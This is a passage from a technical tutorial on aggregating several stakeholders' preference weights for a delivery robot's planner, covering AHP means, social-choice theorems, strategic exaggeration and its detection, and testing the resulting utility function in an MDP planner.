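The arithmetic mean doesn't work on comparison matrices because it can give contradictory ratios. A's weights imply that safety is 8 times as important as speed, and B's imply that speed is 9 times as important as safety. Averaging 8 and 1/9 makes safety about 4.1 times as important as speed, but averaging the mirror entries, 1/8 and 9, makes speed about 4.6 times as important as safety. The geometric mean gives 0.94 and 1.06, which are reciprocals, as mirror entries should be. Bozóki and Csató cite a proof that, within the same general family of means, only the geometric mean keeps the entries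 reciprocal and also multiplies the group's answer by a constant when everyone's answer is multiplied by it.

If some people should count for more than others, their influence becomes an exponent. *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (2023) gives the formula for each entry of the group's matrix:

$$a_{ij} = \prod_k \left(a_{ij}^{(k)}\right)^{r_k}$$

Here $a_{ij}^{(k)}$ is person $k$'s answer and $r_k$ is that person's share of the influence.

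Kułakowski and Szybowski (2024), in *My part is bigger than yours*, note that averaging answers and averaging weights give the same result if the tool uses geometric means throughout. With the eigenvector method the results can differ, a fault known as group incoherence. Bozóki and Csató show this with an example of two people and five objectives. The first person prefers objective 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5. The second prefers 1 to 5, 2 to 4 and 5 to 3. Each of these preferences is by a factor of 2, and both people rate all other pairs as equal.

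| Eigenvector weights in per cent | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 23.06 | 22.43 | 20.26 | 17.02 | 17.23 |
| The other person | 23.06 | 22.43 | 17.23 | 17.02 | 20.26 |
| From the averaged matrix | 22.69 | 23.12 | 18.38 | 17.42 | 18.38 |

The first objective ranks highest under each person's own weights, but the second ranks highest under the weights from the averaged matrix. With the row geometric mean, the two objectives tie in all three cases. Nobody has measured how often group incoherence occurs in practice. The robot has only three objectives, so group incoherence can't affect it.

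Averaging answers can also hide mistakes. If one person's preferences run in a circle and another's run in the same circle backwards, their averaged matrix contains only ones and passes the consistency check perfectly. The tool should therefore check each person's answers before merging them. Kułakowski and Szybowski add that averaging weights leaves people freer to judge in their own way and makes unanswered questions easier to handle.

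### The argument from ratios

Mohammadi and colleagues argue that the arithmetic mean is wrong for weights too. A weight of 0.3 means nothing by itself, since multiplying all of a person's weights by ten would leave their preferences unchanged. Only the ratios between weights carry information, so a tool should average the logarithms of those ratios, which makes "8 times as important" and "an eighth as important" cancel out. They prove that this always gives the rescaled geometric mean.

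The argument explains the disagreement in the opening table. If we compare weights as ratios, B's preference for speed (9 to 1) is slightly stronger than A's preference for safety (8 to 1). If we compare them as differences, A prevails, because A gives safety 0.70 more weight than speed, while B gives speed only 0.53 more than safety.

The arithmetic mean also depends on how each person's weights are scaled before averaging, and having them sum to 1 is a convention. If the tool instead set everyone's energy weight to 1, averaged, and rescaled at the end, safety would get 0.63. If it set everyone's safety weight to 1, safety would get 0.12. Zilberstein and colleagues describe averaging weights scaled as vectors of length 1, which would give safety 0.40 here, and point out that the group has to fix a common scaling. The geometric mean gives safety 0.351 with all of these scalings.

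This matters when someone changes the ends of a scoring scale. With the ranges used so far, A would accept 64 extra minutes to avoid one expected collision, and B would accept less than one. The group's rate is about 10 minutes under the arithmetic mean and 7.5 under the geometric mean. Now suppose an engineer halves the collision range to 1.25, and both people adjust their weights so that their own rates stay exactly the same. The geometric mean still gives 7.5 minutes, but the arithmetic mean now gives about 14. The arithmetic result changes, even though neither person's preferences have, because the adjustment changes the size of A's utilities relative to B's.

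### The argument from plans

The case for the arithmetic mean starts from the plans that the planner has to choose between. Person $k$'s utility for a plan $p$ is the weighted sum of its scores. If everyone uses the same scoring functions, averaging people's utilities gives

$$\sum_k r_k\, u_k(p) = \sum_i \Big(\sum_k r_k\, w_{k,i}\Big)\, s_i(p)$$

The inner sum is the arithmetic mean of the weights for objective $i$, so a planner that uses this mean maximises the stakeholders' average utility. Zilberstein and colleagues chose it for their heart-transplant policy for this reason.

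If people score a measure differently, the tool should average their utilities directly. Suppose A scores duration with the straight line, which gives the detour 0.4, and B uses the sigmoid, which gives it 0.24. With equal influence, the group's speed term for the detour is $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.24 = 0.092$. Dividing by the group's speed weight of 0.35 gives a score of 0.26, which is much closer to B's score because B gives speed more weight.

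A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 gives a deeper reason for adding utilities. *Measure of Morality* (2025) sets it out formally. It makes three assumptions:

- Each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, using the same probabilities as everyone else.
- The group also ranks them by expected utility.
- The group respects the Pareto principle. If everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the group, and if anyone also strictly prefers it, the group does too.

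It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect the ranking:

$$U(p) = c + \sum_k r_k\, u_k(p), \qquad r_k > 0$$

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the conclusion still holds approximately when a group comes close to satisfying the Pareto principle.

The geometric mean of the weights generally doesn't have this form. Suppose the robot can choose between two plans. Plan P scores 0.50 for safety, 0.50 for speed and 0.90 for energy, and plan Q scores 0.55, 0.77 and 0.44. On the ranges used so far, Q has 1.125 expected collisions instead of 1.25 and takes 14.6 minutes instead of 20, but it uses 15.2 Wh instead of 6.

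| Weights | Utility of P | Utility of Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.540 | 0.561 | Q |
| B's | 0.633 | 0.645 | Q |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.587 | 0.603 | Q |
| Geometric mean | 0.611 | 0.601 | P |

A and B disagree about almost everything, but they both prefer Q. With the geometric mean, the robot carries out P.

This happens because one low weight pulls the geometric mean down sharply. Safety loses the most weight because A and B disagree about it most, and energy gains the most because their energy weights are the closest together. A weighted average of A's and B's weights would give energy 0.277 only if B had about three quarters of the influence, and speed would then get 0.48 instead of 0.372. No division of influence between A and B produces the geometric mean's weights, so there must be some pair of plans where A and B both prefer one and the geometric mean's weights favor the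 other.

If two plans differ on only two objectives, the geometric mean can't go against a preference that A and B share, because the ratio between any two of its weights lies between A's ratio and B's. If the plans differ on all three objectives, it can, but never enough to make the robot choose a plan over an alternative that both A and B rate more than about 0.056 higher.

### Two versions of the Pareto principle

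AHP researchers have disagreed about whether the geometric mean satisfies the Pareto principle. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, Ramanathan and Ganesh argued early on that it doesn't, and Forman and Peniwati later replied that it does. Mohammadi and colleagues prove the principle for a variant of the geometric mean, but they apply it to objectives. In this form, it requires that if everyone gives one objective more weight than another, the group does too. Both means satisfy this condition.

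Plans P and Q test the principle over plans, which the arithmetic mean satisfies and the geometric mean can violate. This is the version that matters for a robot, because the planner chooses plans and those plans affect the people nearby. A and B would have good reason to object to a formula that rejects the plan they both want.

On balance, the arithmetic mean is the better choice for merging people's weights in a planner. Its dependence on the scoring ranges is a weakness, but a group can control it by agreeing on the ranges before anyone gives weights and not changing them afterward. The geometric mean is still the right way to turn one person's answers into weights.

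### What equal influence assumes

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the influence shares. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem can't guarantee equal shares unless the size of each person's utilities is meaningful in itself. In the robot's formula, everyone's utility runs from 0, for a mission at its worst on every measure, to 1, for one at its best. Giving A and B equal shares assumes that the difference between 0 and 1 matters equally to both. That may be far from true if A works in the corridor and could be knocked over, while B would only get a parcel late, and their answers wouldn't show it.

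Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, justify equal shares differently. They require that the group's ranking not depend on who holds which preferences. Together with the Pareto principle, expected utility and limits on what other information counts, this requirement leads to a rule that gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds up the utilities.

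The rule has two versions. One takes each person's worst and best from the options available now, and the other takes them from all the options that could arise in the setting. If the corridor and the detour are the only options available, the first version gives each person's favourite a 1 and the other route a 0, so the routes tie. On the second version's fixed scale, B prefers the corridor by 0.37 and A prefers the detour by only 0.24, so they don't tie. Under the first version, as with z-scores, discovering another route could also change how the first two compare, so the second version suits a planner better.

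Because no calculation can prove that the shares are right, it helps to show how much they affect the robot's choice. The robot would take the detour only if A had more than 61 per cent of the influence. A group arguing over whether A deserves 50 or 55 per cent doesn't need to settle the question, since the robot will take the corridor either way.

Kułakowski and Szybowski propose letting the members set the shares themselves. They designed their method for dividing a prize among the authors of a paper. Everyone states how much each member contributed, and the method gives more influence to the statements of those who contributed more. If column $k$ of a table $W$ holds the shares that person $k$ proposes, the final shares $p$ satisfy

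$$W p = p$$

Suppose the robot's stakeholders propose shares of influence in this way.

| Proposed share for | By the safety expert | By the energy expert | By the end user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety expert | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Energy expert | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| End user | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.43 |

The end user gets the largest weight, partly because they claimed 0.6 for themselves. The original argument is that people who did more of the work know more about everyone's contribution. That argument is weaker for a robot, because the robot can hit a passer-by who contributed nothing to the project.

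### Influence that depends on the objective

Because Wohlrab and Garlan's authority levels vary by objective, the group's utility may no longer be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

Suppose A has authority 3 on safety, B has authority 3 on speed, and both have authority 1 on everything else. For each objective, the tool takes the authority-weighted average of their weights, then rescales the averages to sum to 1. The group's weights are 0.471 for safety, 0.363 for speed and 0.166 for energy.

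A considers speed and energy equally important, and B considers speed 1.8 times as important as energy. The group's weights make speed 2.2 times as important, a higher ratio than either person's, because speed has an advocate with extra authority and energy doesn't. The next table shows two equally safe plans for which this causes a problem.

| Scores (safety, speed, energy) | A's utility | B's utility | Group's utility |
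|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.577 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.570 | 0.553 | 0.590 |

Both people prefer the economical plan, but the robot carries out the fast one. This couldn't happen if each person had a single influence share.

Pernecker, Rombach and colleagues (2026), in *WST Multi-Object Spectrograph Fiber Positioners*, describe a more restrained way to use expertise when comparing designs for the 32,000 small robots that would position optical fibres in a planned telescope. The project sorts its selection criteria into categories and has a separate group of reviewers handle the weighting for each, using AHP. Reviewers can belong to several groups, and the project can give individual reviewers more weight within a group. In an initial trial, the four broad criteria received weights of 0.318 for transmission efficiency, 0.304 for reliability and maintenance, 0.285 for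 operational efficiency and 0.094 for technical risk and cost. This arrangement suits questions within one speciality, but people who consider both reliability and cost have to set the exchange rate between them.

The safety expert's knowledge belongs mainly in the robot's collision forecast, because the expert knows better than the end user how many collisions to expect at 2 m/s. But the end user and the people in the corridor also have views on how many minutes an avoided collision is worth.

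### Disputes about facts

Averaging weights does not resolve factual disagreements. If the safety expert expects two collisions in the corridor and the end user expects none, changing the weights won't settle which forecast the planner should use. Averaging may even make things worse, because a person's safety weight can already reflect a mistaken belief about how common collisions are.

Different beliefs also undermine the Pareto principle. Suppose a new route has an untested floor. If the floor is smooth, the robot will be fast but will hit more people, scoring 1 for speed and 0 for safety. If it is rough, the scores are reversed. The old route scores 0.6 on both. The safety expert cares only about safety and is 80 per cent sure that the floor is rough. The end user cares only about speed and is 80 per cent sure that it is smooth. Each expects a utility of 0.8 from the new route, so they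 agree to take it.

They agree because they hold contradictory beliefs. The two expected utilities for the new route add up to 1 under any single probability the planner uses, so their average is 0.5, and the old route is better.

This is why Harsanyi's theorem needs people to share the same probabilities. Peitler and Schlag report Mongin's result that, when both beliefs and values can differ, a group can't satisfy the Pareto principle and also behave as if it had one set of probabilities and one utility function. In response, later researchers have relaxed either the principle or the standard of rationality for the group. The robot's stakeholders can resolve their disagreement more easily by sending someone to test the floor.

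### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem as proof that no fair way of combining preferences exists. The theorem concerns rules that must produce a group ranking of three or more options from any possible set of individual rankings. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The group's ranking covers every pair of options and never runs in a circle.
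- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's choice from a set of options depends only on people's preferences among those options.

The last condition, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, also excludes relevant information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. Peitler and Schlag illustrate this with an example from Pearce about five kindergarten children. Four prefer option x, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to option y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. A rule based only on how the children rank x and y would count four votes for x and one for y. Finding out that the four barely care would require comparing their preference with something else, such as how they would feel about dying themselves.

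The arithmetic mean uses information of this kind, because it measures the strength of each preference against the worst and best levels of the scoring scales, whether or not any available plan reaches them. In the group of A and B, A prefers the detour, B prefers the corridor, and the robot takes the corridor. If B is replaced by the end user from the swing-weight interview, whose weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the robot takes the detour, because the end user prefers the corridor by only 0.01. Arrow's condition would require the same choice in both groups. Few people would want that, so it is reasonable to violate the condition to escape the impossibility.

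The theorem applies to groups that use only rankings. If the stakeholders ranked ten plans and used a program to merge the lists, any merging rule would break one of the theorem's conditions for some set of rankings. Using scores instead brings back the problem of comparing one person's utilities with another's.

### Protecting the person who loses most

An average can be high even if one person does badly. Suppose the robot also has a middle route that scores 0.7 on everything, so A and B both give it a utility of 0.7.

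| Route | A's utility | B's utility | Average | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.705 | 0.479 | 0.57 |
| Detour | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.638 | 0.378 | 0.47 |
| Middle route | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.490 | 0.70 |

The corridor has the highest average utility, by 0.005, but it leaves A considerably worse off. Multiplying the utilities favours the middle route, and so does judging each route by whoever likes it least. Economists who study bargaining use related rules. John Nash's solution multiplies each person's gain over what they would get without an agreement, and the table shows the case in which everyone would get 0 without one. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution aims to give everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

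Unlike the geometric mean of the weights, the product of the utilities never overrules a unanimous preference between two definite outcomes. Problems arise when the outcome depends on chance. If the robot tosses a coin between the corridor and the detour, A expects 0.69 and B expects 0.65. A rule that scores each option by the lowest expected utility rates the coin toss at 0.65, higher than either route. Peitler and Schlag note that neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can come from a group that ranks prospects by expected utility. For a robot that makes hundreds of trips, alternating between routes could be fair, but a planner built to maximise one expected sum will not find that solution.

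A floor is easier to build in. The group keeps the average as its utility function but requires every stakeholder's expected utility to stay at or above an agreed level, such as 0.6. This rules out the corridor and the detour and leaves the middle route. The group needs to choose the level carefully, because a floor of 0.75 would leave the robot with no plan. Like the average, a floor relies on comparing people's utilities.

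### A formula compared with a vote

Instead of averaging, the group could discuss the results and vote. Ignaccolo, Inturri and colleagues (2017) tried both in *Combining Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) with role-playing games for stakeholder engagement*. The study was set in Catania, Sicily, where planners wanted to connect a new metro station to a university district. Forty engineering students split into five groups, playing the university, the bus company, the student council, the city and the metro company. The students had read or heard the results of interviews with the real organisations and spent several sessions studying the options: a bus, an automatic light railway called a Minimetro, a monorail and a ropeway.

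Each group used AHP to compare 13 detailed criteria and the four options. The groups playing the city and the metro company preferred the Minimetro, and the group playing the student council preferred the ropeway. The groups playing the university and the bus company had no strong favourite. All five groups then discussed the results and agreed that the bus was the best short-term solution and the Minimetro was the best long-term one. The Minimetro also ranked first in the geometric mean of their priorities, but the monorail came second, the ropeway third and the bus last.

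Ignaccolo and colleagues conclude that averaging priorities doesn't always represent stakeholders' interests, and recommend averaging their judgments or, if possible, holding a consensus vote. The evidence for this is thin. The students changed the question during their discussion by separating the short term from the long term, and the formula was never applied to the short term. Both methods gave the same result on the question they were both used for.

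Switching to averaged judgments might not have changed much either. *Modelling consensus building in Delphi practices for participated transport planning* (2015) reports another transport-planning experiment, in which averaging judgments and averaging priorities gave the same ranking of five options. Participants could then adjust their priorities in a second round. The group's ranking stayed the same, but its average overlap with the individual rankings rose from 0.74 to 0.80.

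The more useful lesson from Catania is that a discussion can produce an answer the formula could not express. Similarly, the robot's stakeholders might agree on different weights for different times of day.

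## Guarding against overstated preferences

Averaging people's weights gives each person a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the safety expert, the end user and the energy expert each consider their own objective 3 times as important as either of the others. If they answer honestly, each gives their own objective a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, so all three objectives get a group weight of 0.33.

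If the safety expert enters 9 instead of 3, their weights become 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, and safety's group weight rises to 0.41 under the arithmetic mean or 0.42 under the geometric mean. If the other two exaggerate and the safety expert stays honest, safety gets only 0.26. Each person therefore gains weight for their own objective by exaggerating, whatever the others do. If all three exaggerate, every objective returns to 0.33.

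The group has lost information without anyone gaining. Suppose the safety expert really considers safety 9 times as important, while the others' true answer is 3. Honest answers would give safety a weight of 0.41. When everyone enters 9, the tool can't distinguish the expert's sincere answer from the others' exaggerated ones.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who give feedback to AI systems behave strategically once they understand how their answers will be combined. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) argues against averaging preferences at all when people care about the outcome and can misreport what they want.

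### How far one person can push

When speed and energy have equal weights, the robot takes the detour only if safety's weight is above 0.5. Under the arithmetic mean, the safety expert can't achieve this alone, because even putting all their weight on safety raises the group's weight for it to only 0.47. The geometric mean has no such limit, so the expert could make the robot take the detour by claiming that safety is more than 24 times as important as the other objectives.

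Saaty's scale stops at 9, which prevents more extreme claims but, as shown earlier, also distorts honest answers. A tool that combines weights with the arithmetic mean can drop the cap fairly safely, because weights that sum to 1 already work like a budget of points. If three people have equal influence, none of them can move any group weight by more than 1/3. People can still exaggerate, though, by taking points from objectives they care less about.

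Hard constraints are a bigger loophole because averaging doesn't dilute them. An end user who expects the others to outvote them on speed could enter a minimum of 2 m/s as a hard constraint. This is another reason to ask whether the user would rather have no delivery than a slow one.

### Experiments with manipulated matrices

Researchers have simulated attacks on comparison matrices, mostly using AHP to rank options rather than objectives, but the calculation is the same. In *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP*, a briber wants the second-ranked option to win and pays the leading option's strongest supporters to change their answers. Each bribed expert enters 9 when comparing the promoted option with any other, and 1/9 when comparing the leading option with any other.

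The researchers ran this attack on 4,000 simulated groups of 20 experts, who compared five to seven options. It always worked, and bribing one to three experts was usually enough. The simulated briber knew exactly which experts to bribe, which a real one seldom would.

They then tested three defences. The first gives less influence to experts whose weights are far from the group's average, the second gives less to experts whose answers are unusually inconsistent, and the third combines the two. The figures below are for groups whose average consistency index was at most 0.1.

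| Defence | Original winner restored | Order changed when everyone was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | 89% | 8% |
| Inconsistency | 85% | 6% |
| Both | 88% | 5% |

These results depend heavily on how the researchers generated the groups. All 20 experts in a group started from the same true weights, and the honest ones differed only by random error, so anyone far from the average had probably been bribed or was badly mistaken. The robot's stakeholders differ because they want different things, so distance from the average is much weaker evidence of dishonesty.

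Checking for inconsistency doesn't reliably catch overstatement here either. The safety expert's honest answers were 3 for safety over speed, 3 for safety over energy and 1 for speed over energy. Changing both 3s to 9s leaves the answers consistent. The researchers acknowledge that a dishonest person can be consistent, but argue that this is hard with many options, little time and questions in random order. This case has only three objectives, so staying consistent is easy.

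In *Detection of decision-making manipulation in the pairwise comparisons method*, Strada, Ernst and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to recognise three kinds of altered comparison matrix. They generated matrices for five to nine options, altered them by a fixed procedure, and tested the networks on the 20% of the data held out from training.

| Attack | How it alters the answers | Detection rate |
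|---|---|---|
| Naive | Enters the same large number in every comparison involving the promoted option | 89% to nearly 100% |
| Basic | Copies the leader's answers to the promoted option and multiplies them by a factor between 1.1 and 5 | 99% to nearly 100% |
| Advanced | Does the same one answer at a time, stopping once the promoted option is ahead | 90% to 93% |

The networks worked better when Strada and colleagues gave them the answers three at a time. When the input was only the mismatch between each answer and the resulting weights, detection of the basic attack fell to 58 per cent for nine options.

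Each network was trained to detect one known attack, and a computer generated every matrix, honest or altered. Strada and colleagues don't report separately how often the networks flagged honest respondents as dishonest, the figure a group would most need before confronting a colleague. A matrix for three objectives also has only three answers, so there is little pattern to find.

A careful manipulator could also make smaller changes than these. *Almost optimal manipulation of a pair of alternatives* (Szybowski, Kułakowski and Ernst, 2023) calculates the smallest change to a matrix that ties two options, after which a slight nudge puts either one ahead. For the honest safety expert, tying safety with speed means changing the three answers from 3, 3 and 1 to 1, 1.7 and 1.7. Because the change is spread over all three answers, none has to move far. The paper proposes the average size of the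 changes as an index of how easy a ranking is to manipulate, on the grounds that smaller changes are harder to notice, but it doesn't test whether they are.

### The expert who is right and alone

Robust averages give outliers less influence, so they can penalize people who sincerely report unusual preferences. In the opening example, entering 9 puts the safety expert furthest from the group's average. If the tool uses the distance defence with the 5-to-1 ratio from the researchers' worked example, the other two each get 5 times the safety expert's influence. Safety's weight then falls to 0.27, below the 0.33 it would have had if the expert had entered 3.

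That would discourage exaggeration. But the formula treats the safety expert's 9 the same way even if it is sincere, so safety gets 0.27 instead of the 0.42 it would get from the plain geometric mean.

Mohammadi and colleagues propose a stronger version, which starts from the geometric mean and gives each person an influence that falls exponentially with the distance between their weights and the mean. It then recalculates the mean with those influences and repeats until the values stop changing. In their example, five people weight four objectives. Four of them give the last objective a weight between 0.04 and 0.05, and the fifth gives it 0.22. The method reduces the fifth person's influence almost to zero.

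Suppose that last objective is safety and the dissenter is the only one who has read the crash reports. Safety would get 0.081 under the arithmetic mean, 0.066 under the geometric mean and 0.046 under the robust method. The person with the best information would have had practically no effect on the result, and the formula cannot take that information into account because its only inputs are the stakeholders' numbers.

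Mohammadi and colleagues recommend their method where the majority's opinion matters more than giving everyone an equal say, but they don't claim it is better than the plain geometric mean. They also suggest using the calculated influences to find out whose views differ before negotiating, which is the better use for the robot. If the safety expert's influence is low, someone should ask why they entered 9. Unlike a weight, a written reason such as "two people fell over the robot in March" can be checked.

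### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that pick one outcome from three or more without using randomness. If every outcome can win and people may rank the outcomes in any order, the only strategyproof rule is to let one fixed person decide.

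Most of these conditions hold for the robot. The planner usually has many plans to choose from, it doesn't pick at random, and no stakeholder is supposed to be a dictator. The condition about rankings holds only partly, because nobody with positive weights would prefer a plan that is worse on every score. But if three plans each score 1 on a different objective and 0 on the other two, people's weights can put those plans in any order, so the theorem applies fully to the choice among them.

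The theorem shows that lying sometimes helps a person, but it doesn't show that people will know when. *Cognitive Hierarchy and Voting Manipulation* (2017) gives an example with two strategic voters in which misreporting is risky for each because the other may be doing it too, so a cautious voter would do better to stay honest. *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* cites a less comforting result by Sasaki, who found that it is rare for honest pairwise comparisons to be a person's best answer no matter what others do.

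If the robot has only two plans, the theorem doesn't apply, and a majority vote is strategyproof. In the opening example, the safety expert prefers the detour and the other two prefer the corridor, and exaggerating the strength of a preference doesn't change the count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) extends this to systems that face a long series of two-way choices. If everyone's utility is a weighted sum, the system can settle each choice by counting how many people's weights favour each side, and nobody gains by misreporting their weights.

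The drawback is that strength of preference no longer counts, as with the rankings in Arrow's theorem. Two people who have the weights from the swing interview and barely prefer the corridor would outvote one person who puts a weight of 0.8 on safety, even though the detour has the higher average utility.

The robot could also draw one stakeholder at random before each mission and act on that person's weights alone. Nobody would have a reason to lie, since their answers matter only when they alone decide. But the robot would never choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite, such as the middle route in the last section, which both people preferred to a coin toss between their own favourites.

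Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a lottery can lose almost all of the achievable benefit in the worst case, when a few people very strongly prefer one option and most weakly prefer the other. The loss was limited for real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, because that pattern didn't arise.

### Medians

When people choose a single number and each wants the result as close as possible to their own figure, the median is strategyproof. If three people propose speed limits of 1, 1.5 and 2 m/s, the median is 1.5, and it stays at 1.5 even if the third person claims to want 5.

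Weights are harder to protect from exaggeration because they have to sum to 1. In the opening example, the median weight for every objective is 0.2, which rescales to 0.33, and the safety expert's exaggeration has no effect. But suppose the safety expert's true weights are 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for speed and 0.2 for energy, and the others answer as before. The medians are then 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. If the safety expert reports 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead, all three group weights become 0.33. This raises the weight on safety and brings the group's weights closer overall to the expert's true weights.

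Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study medians in systems that learn from people's comparisons of the systems' behaviour. They first show that under an existing method that maximises total welfare, one dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In one small example, a person who doesn't care about a feature claims to dislike it, which tips the choice towards the option they want. Requiring weights to be non-negative prevents this particular kind of false report.

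They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for $k$ people can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare. To do better, they estimate each person's weights, take the median for each feature, and plan cautiously to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. The most anyone can gain by lying then shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

This guarantee assumes that the system can choose its level on each feature independently. For the robot, some plan would then score 1 on safety, speed and energy at once, and everyone would choose it. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the trade-offs that make the robot's stakeholders disagree.

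### Making honesty safe

Payments can also remove the reward for lying. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, people state what each outcome is worth to them, the outcome with the highest total wins, and each person pays for the loss their bid causes the others. Suppose the detour is worth 10 euros to the safety expert, and the corridor is worth 4 to the end user and 3 to the energy expert. The robot takes the detour and the safety expert pays 7 euros. Claiming 100 wouldn't change this payment. If the end user claims 8 instead of 4, the corridor wins by 11 to 10, but the end user pays 7 euros for something worth 4.

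Kleine Buening and colleagues say payments are often impractical. In the robot's case they would also be unfair, because someone who works in the corridor shouldn't have to outbid a colleague to avoid being hit. Points could replace money, but people would spend them freely unless they needed to save some for later decisions.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use the same auction as a model for a broader aim, that stakeholders should not regret having shared information with an AI system that serves them. They consider fear as well as greed. People may keep quiet for fear of upsetting others with a disagreement, being punished for an unusual preference, or having their confusion exploited. One remedy they suggest is to let people tell the system things privately, though this works only if people trust it to use the information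 properly without revealing it.

Private answers would also make it harder to calculate how much to exaggerate. Wohlrab and Garlan's tool lets people revise their preferences after seeing everyone else's, so whoever revises last can work out how much to overstate. The stakeholders could instead exchange reasons openly, as in the early Delphi rounds, and then submit their final weights privately and at the same time. A neutral organiser would still need to see the individual answers to be able to ask the safety expert about the 9.

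## Testing the function in the planner and revising it

Once the weights are final, someone puts the formula into the planner and looks at the routes the robot takes. This is the first time the scoring functions, weights and constraints act together, so a group that approved each of them separately may still dislike the routes they produce.

### What the planner solves

Planners often treat a mission with uncertain outcomes as a Markov decision process. This is a model that lists the states the robot can be in, the actions open to it in each state, and the probability of every result. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, use one for an indoor robot that has to balance travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. They minimise a weighted cost. In terms of utility, the constrained problem is

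$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x_{sa}\,u(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x_{sa}\,m_i(s,a) \le L_i \quad \text{for every limit } i$$

Here $x_{sa}$ is the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, $u(s,a)$ is what that action adds to utility, and $m_i(s,a)$ is what it adds to measure $i$, whose total may not exceed $L_i$. Further equations keep the plan physically possible by requiring the robot to leave each place along the way as often as it arrives there.

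The limits in this problem apply to averages, so single missions can exceed them, as with the battery reserve earlier. The best solution may rely on this. If a fast route has 4 expected collisions and a slow one has 1, a robot that chooses between them by tossing a coin averages 2.5, which exactly meets the safety expert's limit, although it takes the fast route on half its missions. Standard solvers return randomised plans like this. Sukkerd and colleagues add variables that force one action per state, partly because fixed plans are easier to describe.

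A designer can limit bad missions directly by treating "this mission had more than two collisions" as a separate event. The event happens at most once per mission, so its expected count equals its probability, and the same kind of constraint can cap that probability at one in a hundred. The planner then has to track the number of collisions so far, which makes the model larger.

The formula also assumes that a route's utility is the sum of the utilities of its parts. Minutes and expected collisions add up along a route, but a sigmoid score for duration doesn't, because how much another minute lowers the score depends on how late the robot already is.

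A planner can't simply add the collision risks of a path's segments. *Generalizing Multi-Objective Search via Objective-Aggregation Functions* (Peer, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm in a cluttered refrigerator. Two routes to a halfway point carry collision risks of 0.3 and 0.2, and the rest of the path carries a risk of 0.9. The 0.3 and the 0.9 come from the same obstacle, and only the closest approach to an obstacle counts, so that whole path has a risk of 0.9. The 0.2 comes from a different obstacle, so the other path's risk is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.92$. A search that kept only the 0.2 route to the halfway point would discard the safer complete path. Peer and colleagues avoid this by recording each obstacle's risk separately during the search and combining the risks when they compare complete paths.

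### Which weights change the route

Sensitivity analysis means changing an input to see when the answer changes. The small map from Wohlrab and colleagues, who built a tool called OBJUST for setting and explaining weights, is a convenient place to try it. The robot has to get from location 1 to location 5. In the earlier table, the cost ratios for travel time, collisions and privacy were 1, 2 and 1 for the path 1–3–4–5, and 1.172, 1 and 2 for the path 1–2–5. The robot therefore takes 1–2–5 when

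$$1.172\,w_{time} + w_{collision} + 2\,w_{privacy} < w_{time} + 2\,w_{collision} + w_{privacy}$$

which simplifies to

$$w_{collision} > w_{privacy} + 0.172\,w_{time}$$

The robot takes the path 1–2–5 exactly when the collision weight exceeds the privacy weight plus 0.172 times the travel-time weight. This is true of about 43 per cent of all possible weightings. With equal weights, the robot goes through 3 and 4 instead, because the collision weight is 0.33 and would have to exceed 0.39.

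Suppose a group has provisionally agreed on weights of 0.25 for travel time, 0.5 for collisions and 0.25 for privacy. With these weights, the robot goes through location 2. The table shows how far each weight can move before the route changes, if the other two stay in the same ratio.

| Objective | Weight now | The route changes when the weight is |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 0.25 | above 0.66 |
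| Collisions | 0.50 | below 0.37 |
| Privacy | 0.25 | above 0.38 |

Two people who want travel-time weights of 0.2 and 0.5 don't need to settle their disagreement for this trip, because the planner chooses the same route with either weight. Raising the privacy weight from 0.3 to 0.4 does change the route, so a disagreement over those values is worth an hour of the group's time.

The group can also run the planner with each stakeholder's own weights, as suggested for the negotiation. If everyone's weights lead to the same route, so does every weighted arithmetic average of them, and the group doesn't need to decide how much influence each stakeholder gets for that trip.

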